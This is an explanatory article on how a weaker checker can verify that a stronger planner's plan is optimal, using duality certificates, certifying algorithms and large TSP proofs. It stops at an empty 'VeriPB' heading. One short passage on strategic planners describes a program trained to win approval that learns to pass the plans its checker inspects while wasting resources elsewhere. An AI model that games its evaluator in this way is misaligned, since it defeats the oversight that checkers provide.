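# Checking whether a plan is optimal when the planner is stronger than the checker

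## What does it mean to check that a plan is optimal?

A plan is a choice of actions meant to achieve a goal. Examples include a delivery route, a division of jobs among machines and a sequence of moves for a robot. A plan is optimal if no other plan achieves the same goal with less of whatever is being minimized, such as time, fuel or money. Whoever receives a plan often has less time, computing power or skill than the system that made it. They can usually tell whether the plan works, but it is harder to tell whether a better one exists, because that depends on plans that nobody proposed.

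Here, the planner is the system that proposes a plan, and the checker is the weaker party that assesses it. The checker may be a person, a small program, or a second planner with fewer computational resources. Operations research, automated planning and complexity theory have each studied parts of the checker's problem, often using different names for the same ideas.

### Valid plans and optimal plans

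A valid plan reaches the goal and breaks no constraint, whatever it costs. To check validity, the checker replays the plan, and it doesn't need to know how the planner found it. In the standard model of automated planning, a state is a list of variables with their values (the door is open, the parcel is in the van), and each action has a precondition, an effect and a cost. The checker starts from the initial state and takes each action in order, confirming that its precondition holds, applying its effect and adding its cost to the total. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

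Even checking that a plan is valid requires agreement on what counts as valid. Howey and Long could build their plan validator, VAL, described in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003), because the third International Planning Competition had just fixed the meaning of the language contestants used to state their problems.

Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, define a plan's cost as the sum of its actions' costs, and call the plan cost-optimal if no other plan for the same problem costs less. The difficulty is showing that no other plan costs less. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no cheaper plan reaches the goal, and any task it reports as unsolvable has no solution. Validators such as VAL routinely test the correctness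 of plans, but Dold and colleagues judged that certifying optimality was "still in its infancy".

A small example shows the difference. Three robots must carry out three tasks, one task each, at these costs:

| Robot | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, equate the case of one task per robot and one robot per task with the optimal assignment problem, which operations researchers had long studied as matching workers to jobs.

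Suppose that a planner proposes A3, B2, C1: robot A takes task 3, B takes task 2 and C takes task 1. The plan is valid, since every robot has one task and every task has one robot, and it costs 9 + 8 + 3 = 20. It is not optimal, even though it sensibly gives task 1 to robot C, whose cost for that task is far lower than A's or B's. If A and B swap tasks, the new plan A2, B3, C1 costs only 5 + 9 + 3 = 17. The proof consists of this second plan and some addition, and it is equally good whether the second plan came from a search, another planner or a lucky guess.

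### One better plan, or all of them

Now suppose the planner had proposed the plan with cost 17 and claimed that it was optimal. One plan can't prove this, because the checker must also confirm that none of the other five valid plans costs less. Those plans cost 20, 22, 22, 23 and 24. Listing all six is easy, but with twenty robots and twenty tasks there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ plans, and a computer that evaluated a billion every second would need about 77 years. For assignment problems, the checker can avoid listing every plan by using a small set of prices that proves 17 is optimal with simple arithmetic, but many planning problems have no known equivalent.

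To describe this asymmetry, complexity theorists first turn optimisation problems into yes-or-no questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, for example, presents the travelling salesman problem as the question of whether, given a list of cities and the distances between them, there is a round trip through all the cities whose length is within a given limit. Theorists then ask how the time or memory needed to answer the question grows with the size of the input. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

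NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a checker can confirm quickly. "Is there a tour shorter than this one?" is in NP because a shorter tour is evidence for "yes". In coNP, every "no" has such evidence, but a "yes" may not. "Is this tour optimal?" is in coNP because a shorter tour proves that the answer is "no", while nothing so simple proves that the answer is "yes".

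Deciding whether a given travelling salesman tour is minimal is coNP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in coNP. *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) credits the first proof to Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz and gives a second, different proof. Having the planner's tour therefore does not make the general problem easy.

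If a checker tries small changes to a plan, as with the swap of A and B, and none of them helps, it still hasn't proved that the plan is optimal, because a very different plan may be better. Planners use the same idea, called local search. *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977) proves that unless P equals NP (P being the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly), any local search whose individual steps are fast will on some inputs stop at tours arbitrarily far from the optimum. This result concerns worst cases, and local search often does well in practice.

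Checking optimality can be even harder when the plan is a sequence of actions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it runs. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether a plan of at most *k* steps exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in that class. It is this hard because a planning problem with a compact description may have only solutions with exponentially many steps. Bylander's method keeps the memory small by guessing a halfway state, checking whether one plan leads from the start to that state and another from there to the goal, and splitting each half again in the same way. The memory grows only with the number of successive splits, but the running time can be enormous. The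 better plan that would refute a claim of optimality may also be too long to write down, so a checker may be unable to refute a false claim by presenting a better plan, which is otherwise easier than confirming a true one.

Some of this rests on the conjecture that NP and coNP differ, which nobody has proved. If they were equal, every optimal tour would have a short proof of its optimality, though finding it might take very long. Most complexity theorists expect that they differ. Whether P equals NP was also still open in late November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's VP≠VNP conjecture, the algebraic analogue of P≠NP, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

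### Bounds and certificates

If *c* is the cost of the proposed plan and *c*\* is the cost of an optimal one, the optimality gap is *c* − *c*\*. In the example, *c* is 20, *c*\* is 17 and the gap is 3. A checker seldom knows *c*\*, but it can still find lower and upper bounds on it.

The cost of any valid plan is an upper bound on *c*\*, because no valid plan costs less than an optimal one. The proposed plan gives an upper bound of 20, and the swap lowers it to 17.

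A lower bound is a number that no valid plan's cost can fall below. Proving one requires an argument that covers all valid plans at once, and the usual method is to relax the problem by dropping a constraint. Suppose each robot can take its own lowest-cost task, even if two robots pick the same one. A's task then costs 5, B's costs 8 and C's costs 3, for a total of 16. Every valid plan gives each robot a task that costs at least this much, so no valid plan can cost less than 16. The checker gets this bound from three entries in the table, without examining any complete plan.

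With *U* for the cheapest valid plan so far and *L* for the lower bound, the gap obeys

*c* − *U* ≤ *c* − *c*\* ≤ *c* − *L*.

For the proposed plan that gives 20 − 17 = 3 at least and 20 − 16 = 4 at most.

A planner can supply a certificate, which is extra data that lets the checker confirm the lower bound without having to work it out alone. In the design by Dold and colleagues, a validator such as VAL replays the plan and determines its cost. A separate verifier then uses the original task, that cost and the certificate to confirm that no plan is cheaper. Neither program has to repeat the planner's search. The two most important properties of such a scheme are soundness, which means the verifier never accepts a false claim, and completeness, which means every true claim has a certificate. Completeness alone is a weak guarantee, since the certificate may be astronomically long.

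### Three verdicts

The checker can prove that a plan is within a tolerance of the optimum if *c* − *L* is no larger than that tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, this proves the plan optimal. To prove the plan suboptimal, the checker needs a lower-cost valid plan or a proof that one exists. If it can prove neither, the result is undetermined. Both proofs can apply to the same plan. For example, a checker that tolerates an excess of 4 should accept the plan at 20 even though the plan at 17 shows that it is suboptimal.

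A lower bound alone never proves a plan suboptimal. Without the plan at 17, the checker would have only a proposal at 20 and a bound of 16. The difference of 4 could be waste in the proposal or slack in the bound, which came from a relaxed problem whose solution no real team of robots can carry out. In fact 3 of the 4 is waste and 1 is slack, but the checker can't work out that split from the bound. The plan at 17 is optimal even though it is 1 above the same bound, so anyone who treats distance from a lower bound as a measure of how bad a plan is will sometimes fault an optimal plan.

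The verdict "undetermined" can easily arise in practice. In the robot experiments of *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026), a search that guarantees shortest plans became impractically slow once the researchers combined all the sources of complexity. A greedy search, which offers no such guarantee, was faster and gave plans of similar length, so the researchers reasonably recommended it for use while the robot is running. However, they knew the plans were similar in length only because they had also run the slow search. A checker who receives a greedy plan without a bound on the shortest possible length has nothing to compare it with.

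### Cheaper by what measure?

Whether a plan is optimal depends on the cost model, the agreed rule that assigns a cost to each plan. Planning researchers use more than one cost model. In *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025), a plan is optimal if no shorter one exists, so every action counts the same. By that standard, all six robot plans are optimal, since each consists of three assignments. Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish shortest plans from lowest-cost plans for this reason, and point out that two plans of equal cost can differ vastly in length.

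Whether a plan is optimal depends on the numbers in the model as much as on its form. If robot A's cost for task 2 were 9 instead of 5, the plan A2, B3, C1 would cost 21, and the planner's original proposal, at 20, would be the best of the six. Gerkey and Matarić accordingly call an allocation optimal if no better one exists given all the information in the system, including its noise and inaccuracy. They also warn that the robots' estimates may omit effects that count towards the performance of the whole system and can do serious harm. A proof of optimality does not cover these omitted effects, and errors in the model may appear only while a plan is being carried out.

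### Weaker checkers and their planners

A checker can be weaker than the planner because it has less time, computing power, skill or information. A dispatcher may have to answer before the vans leave, and a laptop may have to audit what a data centre produced overnight. An amateur can study a grandmaster's move for a week and still not understand why it was played. The planner may also have sensor readings or price lists that the checker has never seen.

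Certificates reduce the time and computing power the checker needs, because they shift work to the planner. They also reduce the skill needed, because checking inequalities takes less insight than inventing a plan. They help less when the checker lacks information. A proof that 17 is the minimum for the cost table doesn't show that the table is right.

The type of planner also matters, and three types are common. One is an exact solver whose method guarantees the optimum in theory but whose code may have bugs. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) observes that a user of an ordinary program generally has no way of knowing whether a bug has corrupted the output. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn shows a commercial mathematics package, Mathematica 4.2, failing on a small integer optimisation problem.

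Running a second solver is a common precaution against such bugs. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reports that a differently built search returned no plan shorter than the supposed optimum on any of 120 problems. A shorter plan would have exposed an error. Not finding one is weaker evidence that the supposed optima are correct, partly because the second search used a type of estimate that can overstate the remaining distance to the goal, which can make a search miss a shorter plan.

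Another kind of planner is learned and performs well on average. A neural network trained on past routes may produce excellent plans most of the time, but its design doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular plan. The checker can use its record to predict how well it will do on similar problems, but the record is little help with an unusual one.

The third is strategic, meaning that what it submits depends on how the checker will judge it. A haulage contractor paid by the mile has an incentive to propose the longest route the client will accept, and a program trained to win approval can end up doing the same. Such a planner may do well on every plan the checker inspects and waste money on the rest. It can't mislead a sound verifier about what the certificate covers, because a false bound fails the check no matter who supplied it.

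## When does a plan come with a short proof that nothing is cheaper?

For some planning problems, every optimal plan has a short certificate that a checker can confirm with simple arithmetic. Examples include giving each robot one task, finding the cheapest route through a road network, and shipping goods from factories to shops at the lowest cost. In all three, the certificate is a list of prices.

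### Prices that prove a plan optimal

In the earlier robot example, suppose the planner proposes A2, B3, C1 at a cost of 17 and also supplies prices of 5, 8 and 3 for the robots and 0, 0 and 1 for the tasks. For each of the nine pairings, the checker adds the robot's price to the task's price and confirms that the sum is no more than the cost:

| | Task 1 (price 0) | Task 2 (price 0) | Task 3 (price 1) |
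|---|---|---|---|
| A (price 5) | 5 ≤ 6 | 5 ≤ 5 | 6 ≤ 9 |
| B (price 8) | 8 ≤ 8 | 8 ≤ 8 | 9 ≤ 9 |
| C (price 3) | 3 ≤ 3 | 3 ≤ 7 | 4 ≤ 9 |

Every valid plan uses each robot once and each task once, so it costs at least the sum of all six prices, which is 17. The proposed plan costs exactly 17, so it is optimal.

Letting each robot take its cheapest task gave a bound of only 16. The prices also show that task 3 costs every robot at least 1 more than that robot's price, and some robot has to do it.

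A pairing's slack is its cost minus its two prices, and a plan exceeds the bound by the total slack of its pairings. The rejected plan A3, B2, C1 cost 20 because A3 has a slack of 3. This doesn't show that A3 is the only faulty choice, because prices of 5, 7, 3 and 0, 0, 2 also prove the bound of 17, and with those prices A3 has a slack of 2 and B2 has a slack of 1.

### Linear programs and weak duality

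The prices are a dual solution, a term from linear programming. A linear program asks for a list of numbers *x* that minimises a weighted sum while obeying linear constraints. In compact form, the problem is to minimise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, where *c* holds the costs, and each row of *A* with its entry in *b* expresses one constraint. A dual solution gives each constraint a price. It is a list *y* ≥ 0 that satisfies *yA* ≤ *c*. For every *x* that obeys the constraints,

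*y*·*b* ≤ *y*·(*Ax*) = (*yA*)·*x* ≤ *c*·*x*.

The first step holds because *Ax* is at least *b* and no price is negative, and the last because *yA* is at most *c* and no entry of *x* is negative. So *y*·*b* is a lower bound on the cost of every solution, a result called weak duality.

*Robots in the huddle* (Nam and Shell, 2019) writes the robot problem in this form. It sets *x*ᵢⱼ to 1 if robot *i* takes task *j* and to 0 otherwise, and requires the entries for each robot to add up to 1, and likewise for each task. Because these constraints are equations, their prices may be negative. Dropping the requirement that the entries be whole numbers gives a linear program. This program allows half a robot to do a task, but in assignment problems that never lowers the minimum cost.

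Strong duality adds that if a linear program and its dual both have solutions, some *x* and some *y* give exactly the same value. This is harder to prove, but Mehlhorn, McConnell, Näher and Schweitzer point out in their survey that the checker doesn't need it. Weak duality is enough to make the checker sound. Strong duality makes the proof format complete, because it guarantees that a certificate exists.

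Most solvers for large linear programs use rounded numbers for speed, so the plan's cost and the sum of the prices may not match exactly. Mehlhorn and his co-authors describe a remedy in their survey. The solver also reports which variables may be non-zero, and the checker uses that list to recalculate the solution and the prices in exact fractions. If both obey their constraints, both are optimal.

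### What checking costs

With *n* robots and *n* tasks, the checker makes *n*² comparisons, about as much work as reading the cost table. Standard methods for finding the best assignment take on the order of *n*³ steps. For a thousand robots, checking takes a million comparisons, while finding the assignment takes roughly a billion steps.

The advantage can be smaller in practice, because solvers often need far fewer steps than their worst case. In *IsaGraphLib*, Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues (2026) paired fast solvers with checkers they had formally proved correct. They divided the time for the whole computation, including producing and checking the certificate, by the time the solver alone needed. The highest ratio across 18 families of test problems was 3.69, for very dense shipping networks, so the certificate and other overheads could take longer than the solving. The researchers suspect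 that extra connections give the solver more ways to route the goods, while the checker must still examine every connection.

Prices can also show that a plan is still optimal after costs change. If A's cost for task 1 falls from 6 to 5, all nine inequalities still hold, so the plan is still optimal. Nam and Shell use this kind of sensitivity analysis to give each robot, for each of its costs, a range within which the current assignment stays optimal. A robot contacts others only when a cost leaves its range. The assignment may still be optimal then, because other costs may have changed too, so the robot consults progressively more teammates before anyone recomputes the whole plan. This reduced team-wide communication by at least 45% in every scenario they studied.

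### A table of distances

For a route, the prices are distances from the starting point. Suppose a planner must find a route from a depot to a shop. One-way roads run from the depot to a mill (length 4), from the depot to a bridge (2), from the bridge to the mill (1), from the mill to the shop (5) and from the bridge to the shop (7). The planner proposes going by the bridge and then the mill, for a total length of 8. It supplies distances of 0 for the depot, 2 for the bridge, 3 for the mill and 8 for the shop.

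For each road, the checker confirms that the distance at the road's end is at most the distance at its start plus the road's cost. Adding these inequalities along any route from the depot to the shop cancels the distances in between and shows that the route costs at least 8. Checking each of the five roads once is therefore enough to cover every route.

To confirm that the whole table is correct, the checker must also verify that every place except the start has an incoming road that accounts for its distance exactly. Mehlhorn and his coauthors show in their survey that a wrong table can meet this condition if some roads cost nothing. Suppose a road of cost 1 leads from the start to *u*, and free roads join *u* and *v* in both directions. A table of zeros passes every test, because *u* accounts for *v* and *v* accounts for *u*, although both are really at distance 1. To rule this out, the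 planner numbers the places, and any free road that accounts for a distance must lead from a lower number to a higher one. A checker that checks only one route is safe without the numbering, because zero is still a valid lower bound and the route's actual cost won't match it.

In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah wrote a checker of this kind and proved it correct. The checker and proof together take about 450 lines. Arithmetic overflow could also cause errors, so a C version in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* uses number formats in which the sum of a distance and a road cost can't overflow. Finding shortest routes is already fast when no cost is negative, so a certificate saves little time here. Its main benefit is that much less software has to be trusted.

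### Prices from an auction

Some planners produce prices as a by-product. Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, describes methods in which people bid for objects. In a version for robots, each task has a surcharge that starts at zero. A robot without a task compares the tasks by cost plus surcharge and takes the cheapest, displacing any robot that already has it. It then raises that task's surcharge until the task is worse than its second choice by a small amount *ε*. With *ε* = 0.25, the example takes four bids:

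| Bid | Robot | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Takes | New surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 5 | 9 | Task 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 9.25 | 9 | Task 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | C | 4.25 | 8.25 | 9 | Task 1, from B | 5.5 |
| 4 | B | 13.5 | 9.25 | 9 | Task 3 | 0.5 |

The result is A2, B3, C1. With the final surcharges, the cheapest options for A, B and C cost 6.25, 9.25 and 8.25, which add up to 23.75. Every valid plan includes all three surcharges, which total 7.25, so no plan can cost less than 23.75 − 7.25 = 16.5. Plan costs are whole numbers, so the minimum is at least 17.

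The same reasoning works for any number *n* of robots. When a robot takes a task, that task is within *ε* of the robot's cheapest option, and this stays true because surcharges on the other tasks can only rise. The finished plan therefore costs at most *nε* more than the bound. If all costs are whole numbers and *ε* is less than 1/*n*, the plan is optimal. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) also explains this limit by noting that the final assignment would be exactly optimal in a slightly different problem, where the value of each chosen pairing changes by at most *ε*.

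Bertsekas shows that the auction may never end if *ε* is zero, although that setting would seem to give the best guarantee. If three people want the same two objects equally, two of them can keep displacing each other without raising a price. A very small *ε* can cause long price wars, so practical versions start with a large *ε* and reduce it in stages. *The equivalence between two classic algorithms for the assignment problem* (2018) gives a running time for this approach of order *nm* log(*nW*), where *m* is the number of permitted pairings and *W* reflects the size of the values. If every pairing is permitted, the running time is of order *n*³ log(*nW*).

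Any surcharges give a valid lower bound, because the checker works out each robot's cheapest option itself. The checker therefore doesn't need a record of the auction. Poor surcharges, whether from a bug or from a neural network trained to guess them, only weaken the bound.

### When the planner supplies no prices

A checker that receives only the plan can look for a chain of exchanges that saves money. For each ordered pair of robots, it calculates how much the first robot's cost would change if it took over the second's task. In the plan A3, B2, C1, robot A's cost would fall by 4 if it took task 2 from B, and B's cost would rise by 1 if it took task 3 from A. The exchange saves 3 and gives the plan that costs 17.

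The checker has to consider cycles of exchanges of any length, because a plan can be improved even when no swap between two robots lowers its cost. Suppose each of three robots can do its own task at a cost of 2, the next robot's task at 1, and the remaining task at 4. The plan in which each does its own task costs 6, and any swap between two robots raises that to 7. If each robot takes the next robot's task, the cost falls to 3.

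If no cycle saves money, the plan is optimal. Any other valid plan differs from the current one by a set of separate cycles, and the difference in cost is the sum of the cycles' effects on cost, so if the other plan is cheaper, at least one cycle must save money. *A Formal Analysis of Capacity Scaling Algorithms for Minimum-Cost Flows* (Abdulaziz and Ammer, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the same criterion for shipping goods through a network, of which assignment is a special case. In that problem, a cycle reroutes some of the goods without changing the supply at any site.

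Unlike local search, this test can't stop at a poor plan. The number of cycles is enormous, but the checker can use shortest-path methods to detect a money-saving cycle without listing them all. *Frustrated Systems*, which applies such methods to physics, explains this for flows. For *n* robots, detection takes on the order of *n*³ steps, so the checker does about as much work as a planner would.

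If the search finds no such cycle, the distances it calculated are a certificate. For the plan that costs 17, they give robot prices of 6, 9 and 4 and task prices of −1, −1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each robot price and adding 1 to each task price gives the original prices of 5, 8, 3 and 0, 0, 1.

Planners can use exchanges too. *A Distributable and Computation-flexible Assignment Algorithm* (Liu and Shell, 2012) describes a method that starts from any assignment of robots to tasks and improves it through generalised swaps until it is optimal. The robots have a valid plan throughout, so they can stop early if they run out of time.

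### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. The idea became a design principle through LEDA, a library of data structures and algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) describe the bug that prompted this design principle. In 1991, LEDA added a program to test whether a network could be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing. They took some days to find the bug.

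The program had supplied a drawing with each "yes" but no evidence with a "no", which was a claim about every possible drawing. Mehlhorn and Näher changed it to return, with each "no", a part of the network that made such a drawing impossible. From about 1995, they rebuilt all the algorithms in the LEDA library on the same principle (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, 2019). By 2010, nobody had found an error in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use.

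Checkers can also have bugs. LEDA's checker for matchings, which pair up as many members of a network as possible, fits on one page, while the description of the algorithm and its implementation takes 15. Its developers had thought it too simple to be wrong. Researchers trying to prove it correct found that it never confirmed that the proposed pairs were connected in the network, so it checked the bound without fully checking that the plan was valid. A first attempt to verify LEDA's checkers formally, around 2000, had failed. Successful proofs came between 2011 and 2014, but they covered translations of the checkers into other languages, not the original C++ code.

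The alternative is to prove the planner correct, which is usually harder. Abdulaziz and Ammer found a gap in every combinatorial proof they knew of for an important step in minimum-cost flow algorithms, and had to fill it. Proven planners can also be slow. The assignment solver in *IsaGraphLib* took up to about a hundred times as long as the best conventional solvers. Abdulaziz and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which uses the conventional solver's answer if the certificate passes and runs the proven solver if it doesn't. The hybrid needs this fallback because a plan may be optimal even when its certificate is wrong and fails the check.

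### Easy to check and easy to solve

Duality makes these problems easy to check because it provides evidence for both answers to the question "Is there a plan that costs at most *k*?" A plan within that limit proves "yes", and prices that add up to more than *k* prove "no", so the question is in both NP and coNP. Being in both doesn't by itself guarantee a fast way to find the answer. Mathematicians had proved strong duality by about 1950, but the first method guaranteed to solve every linear program quickly didn't come until 1979.

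Fast methods now exist for these problems, so a checker with enough time could solve them without the planner, though the certificate makes its work faster and simpler. The planner's extra power matters more in problems with no known fast method, but there prices often prove less. For example, if a route must also stay within a fuel limit, the table of distances still gives a lower bound, but the cheapest permitted route may cost more than that bound.

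## How is optimality proved for routing, scheduling and other hard allocation problems?

Suppose the van in the road example has a tank holding 8 units of fuel. The roads from the depot to the mill and from the bridge to the shop use 4 units each, and the other three roads use 3 each. The shortest route, by the bridge and then the mill, has length 8 but uses 9 units, so the van can't take it. The other two routes have length 9 and use 7 units. A planner that proposes either is right, but the table of distances proves only that no route is shorter than 8.

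Putting a price on fuel improves the bound. If each unit of fuel costs 0.5, the length plus the fuel cost is 12.5 on all three routes. A permitted route spends at most 4 on fuel, so its length is at least 8.5. No other set of prices gives a higher bound, because weak duality also applies to fractional plans, and one such plan has a length of 8.5. It sends half a van along the route of length 8 and half along a route of length 9, which uses the 8 units of fuel allowed. Allowing such splits often lowers the minimum cost in routing, scheduling and packing, unlike in assignment problems.

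Routing, scheduling and similar allocation problems are integer programs, which are linear programs whose variables must be whole numbers, or mixed-integer programs, in which only some must be. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, point out that small certificates of optimality may not exist for such problems. In practice, planners prove optimality by splitting the problem into cases and by rounding, and a checker can follow a record of both.

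### Splitting into cases

Every route either uses the road from the bridge to the mill or avoids it. If a route avoids it, distances of 0 for the depot, 2 for the bridge, 4 for the mill and 9 for the shop prove that the route's length is at least 9. If a route uses it, that route must be the one that needs 9 units of fuel. Therefore, no permitted route is shorter than 9.

Optimality can be proved by branch and bound. The planner splits the problem into cases and keeps splitting those that remain open. It closes a case when a bound shows that nothing in it beats the best plan found so far, or when it contains no valid plan. The cases form a tree, and the tree is a certificate if each final case, or leaf, comes with its own dual values (multipliers on the constraints). The checker confirms that every split covers all the possibilities and that the dual values at each leaf prove the bound. The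 difficulty is that the number of leaves can double with every level of the tree, so thirty levels can produce more than a billion leaves.

### Rounding a constraint

The van's planner could also have finished by rounding. All the lengths are whole numbers, so a route of length at least 8.5 has length at least 9. A cutting plane applies the same reasoning to a constraint. Suppose 2*x* + 2*y* ≥ 3, where *x* and *y* are whole numbers. Dividing by 2 gives *x* + *y* ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, *x* + *y* ≥ 2. The new constraint keeps every whole-number solution but cuts off fractional ones such as *x* = *y* = 0.75, hence the name. The checker only has to repeat the division and the rounding.

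Szeider (2026), in *PBLean*, gives a packing example in which rounding matters much more. Restated in terms of vans, it has five vans that carry 14 units each and twelve parcels, of sizes 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 5 and six of size 4. The sizes add up to 70, exactly the capacity of the five vans, so the total doesn't rule out a fit. But if sizes are counted in whole blocks of 4, each van has room for three blocks, so five vans hold 15. The four largest parcels take at least two blocks each and the other eight at least one each, so together they need at least 16. Five vans are therefore too few, and a plan that uses six is optimal.

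Ralph Gomory showed that when all the variables are whole numbers, cutting planes can prove optimality without splitting. Most modern solvers use both cuts and splitting, because cuts raise the bounds and so reduce the number of cases.

### A tour of 85,900 cities

The best-known large certificate of this kind is for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 "cities", which came from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. Records kept by the University of Waterloo list 15 successive best tours, starting with one that David Johnson found in 1991. Keld Helsgaun found the last, of length 142,382,641, on 2 May 2004 with LKH, a local-search program. His tour was less than 0.1% shorter than Johnson's, and nobody knew it was optimal until April 2006.

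The proof took far more computing, about 136 CPU years on clusters of computers between February 2005 and April 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) then presented a certificate and a program to check it, because few people could repeat such a long computation.

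The relaxation for the travelling salesman problem gives each link between two cities a value between 0 and 1 and requires the values at every city to add up to 2. Real tours also obey many other rules. For example, a tour must enter and leave any group that contains some but not all of the cities, so the values of the links crossing the group's border must add up to at least 2. Adding such rules removes fractional solutions and raises the lower bound on the tour's length. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson needed so few rules for a tour of 49 American cities that a reader could check the dual values by hand. The certificate for the 85,900-city tour has 18,312 rules.

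With these rules, one set of prices proves that every tour has a length of at least 142,381,678.19, which is about 963 less than the length of Helsgaun's tour. The checker can discard any link whose slack (its length minus the relevant prices) is larger than this gap, because no tour shorter than Helsgaun's can use it. This leaves 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links. A tree of cases covers the tours that use only these links, and the prices at every leaf give a bound above 142,382,640. Since all lengths are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641, the length of Helsgaun's tour.

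The prices came from software that rounds its numbers, so some slightly violate the inequalities. The checker lowers the bound just enough to make up for each violation. It does this in exact arithmetic and contains no linear-program solver.

The certificate occupies 8.1 MB when compressed, and the checking program has 6,646 lines. A check takes about 569 hours, or 24 days, on the type of processor that would need 136 years to find the proof, so checking is roughly 2,100 times less work. Checking the leaves takes 70 seconds. The checker spends almost all of its time on 826 rules that match no known pattern. For each of these, it confirms that every tour obeys the rule by solving a smaller travelling salesman problem. Five other rules would have taken more than 100 hours each, so the certificate includes proofs for them. Including proofs for the rest would have made checking faster but the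 file much larger.

The ratio of 2,100 somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because much of the 136 years was spent on unsuccessful searches. The University of Waterloo lists 20 search trees, the largest with 16,267 subproblems. The last tree, which used what the team had learnt from the others, had 243 subproblems and took 286 CPU days. That run alone took only about twelve times as much CPU time as checking.

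### A walk to 81,998 bars

A more recent tour visits 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives its length as 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking, and describes the problem as the largest on real roads with a proven optimum. Again, the tour was found before it was proved optimal. Helsgaun received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024 and had a tour of that length the next day. William Cook, Daniel Espinoza, Marcos Goycoolea and Helsgaun completed the proof in March 2025.

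The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how the team built the lower bound. The team spent longer than before on finding rules and compared 16 possible splits each time before choosing one. The search tree had 2,121 subproblems, compared with 386,025 for a 2021 tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, and total computing time fell from about 97 CPU years to 44. The team acknowledges that it may have been lucky with this example.

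As a safeguard, the team had the program search for all tours no longer than Helsgaun's, so that it would have to find an optimal tour again. If a faulty step had discarded all of those tours, the search would have found none. This is a useful test of the program, but it isn't a certificate that an outsider could check without trusting the solver. The account describes no such file, whereas Applegate and colleagues provided one for the 85,900-city problem.

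### VIPR

The checker for the 85,900-city tour works only for travelling salesman problems. Cheung and colleagues designed a general format, VIPR, for mixed-integer programs. It turns the tree of cases into a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. Their example is a proof that no whole numbers *x* and *y* satisfy these three constraints:

- (1) 2*x* + 3*y* ≥ 1
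- (2) 3*x* − 4*y* ≤ 2
- (3) −*x* + 6*y* ≤ 3

| Line | Statement | Reason | Holds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | contradiction | (1) fails if *x* and *y* are both at most 0 | *x* ≤ 0, *y* ≤ 0 |
| 5 | contradiction | (3) fails if *x* ≤ 0 and *y* ≥ 1 | *x* ≤ 0, *y* ≥ 1 |
| 6 | *y* ≥ 1/4 | combine (2) with *x* ≥ 1 | *x* ≥ 1 |
| 7 | *y* ≥ 1 | round up line 6 | *x* ≥ 1 |
| 8 | contradiction | combine (2), (3) and line 7 | *x* ≥ 1 |
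| 9 | contradiction | lines 4 and 5 cover every *y* | *x* ≤ 0 |
| 10 | contradiction | lines 8 and 9 cover every *x* | always |

A real VIPR file also gives the multipliers for each combination, so the checker only does exact arithmetic and tracks assumptions. The same steps can prove that a plan is optimal. If a plan costs 17 and all costs are whole numbers, the planner can add the constraint that the cost is at most 16 and derive a contradiction. VIPR can also derive a lower bound directly. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) proves that if a certificate is valid, the optimum lies within the certificate's stated range.

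Solvers usually simplify a problem before they search, a stage called presolving. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) explains that the open-source solver SCIP can't yet certify this stage. SCIP's certificate proves a bound for the simplified problem, and a separate check shows that the final plan works in the original one. If presolving wrongly removed a better plan, the certificate and the final plan could both still pass their checks.

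The other gap is between the problem in the file and the one the user intended. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that an implementation error can make the two differ. Part of this gap can now be checked. *RPX* (2026) certifies how an integer program relates to an AI agent's rewrite of it, without solving either. On 240 pairs, the median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest took 57.8 seconds.

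### VeriPB

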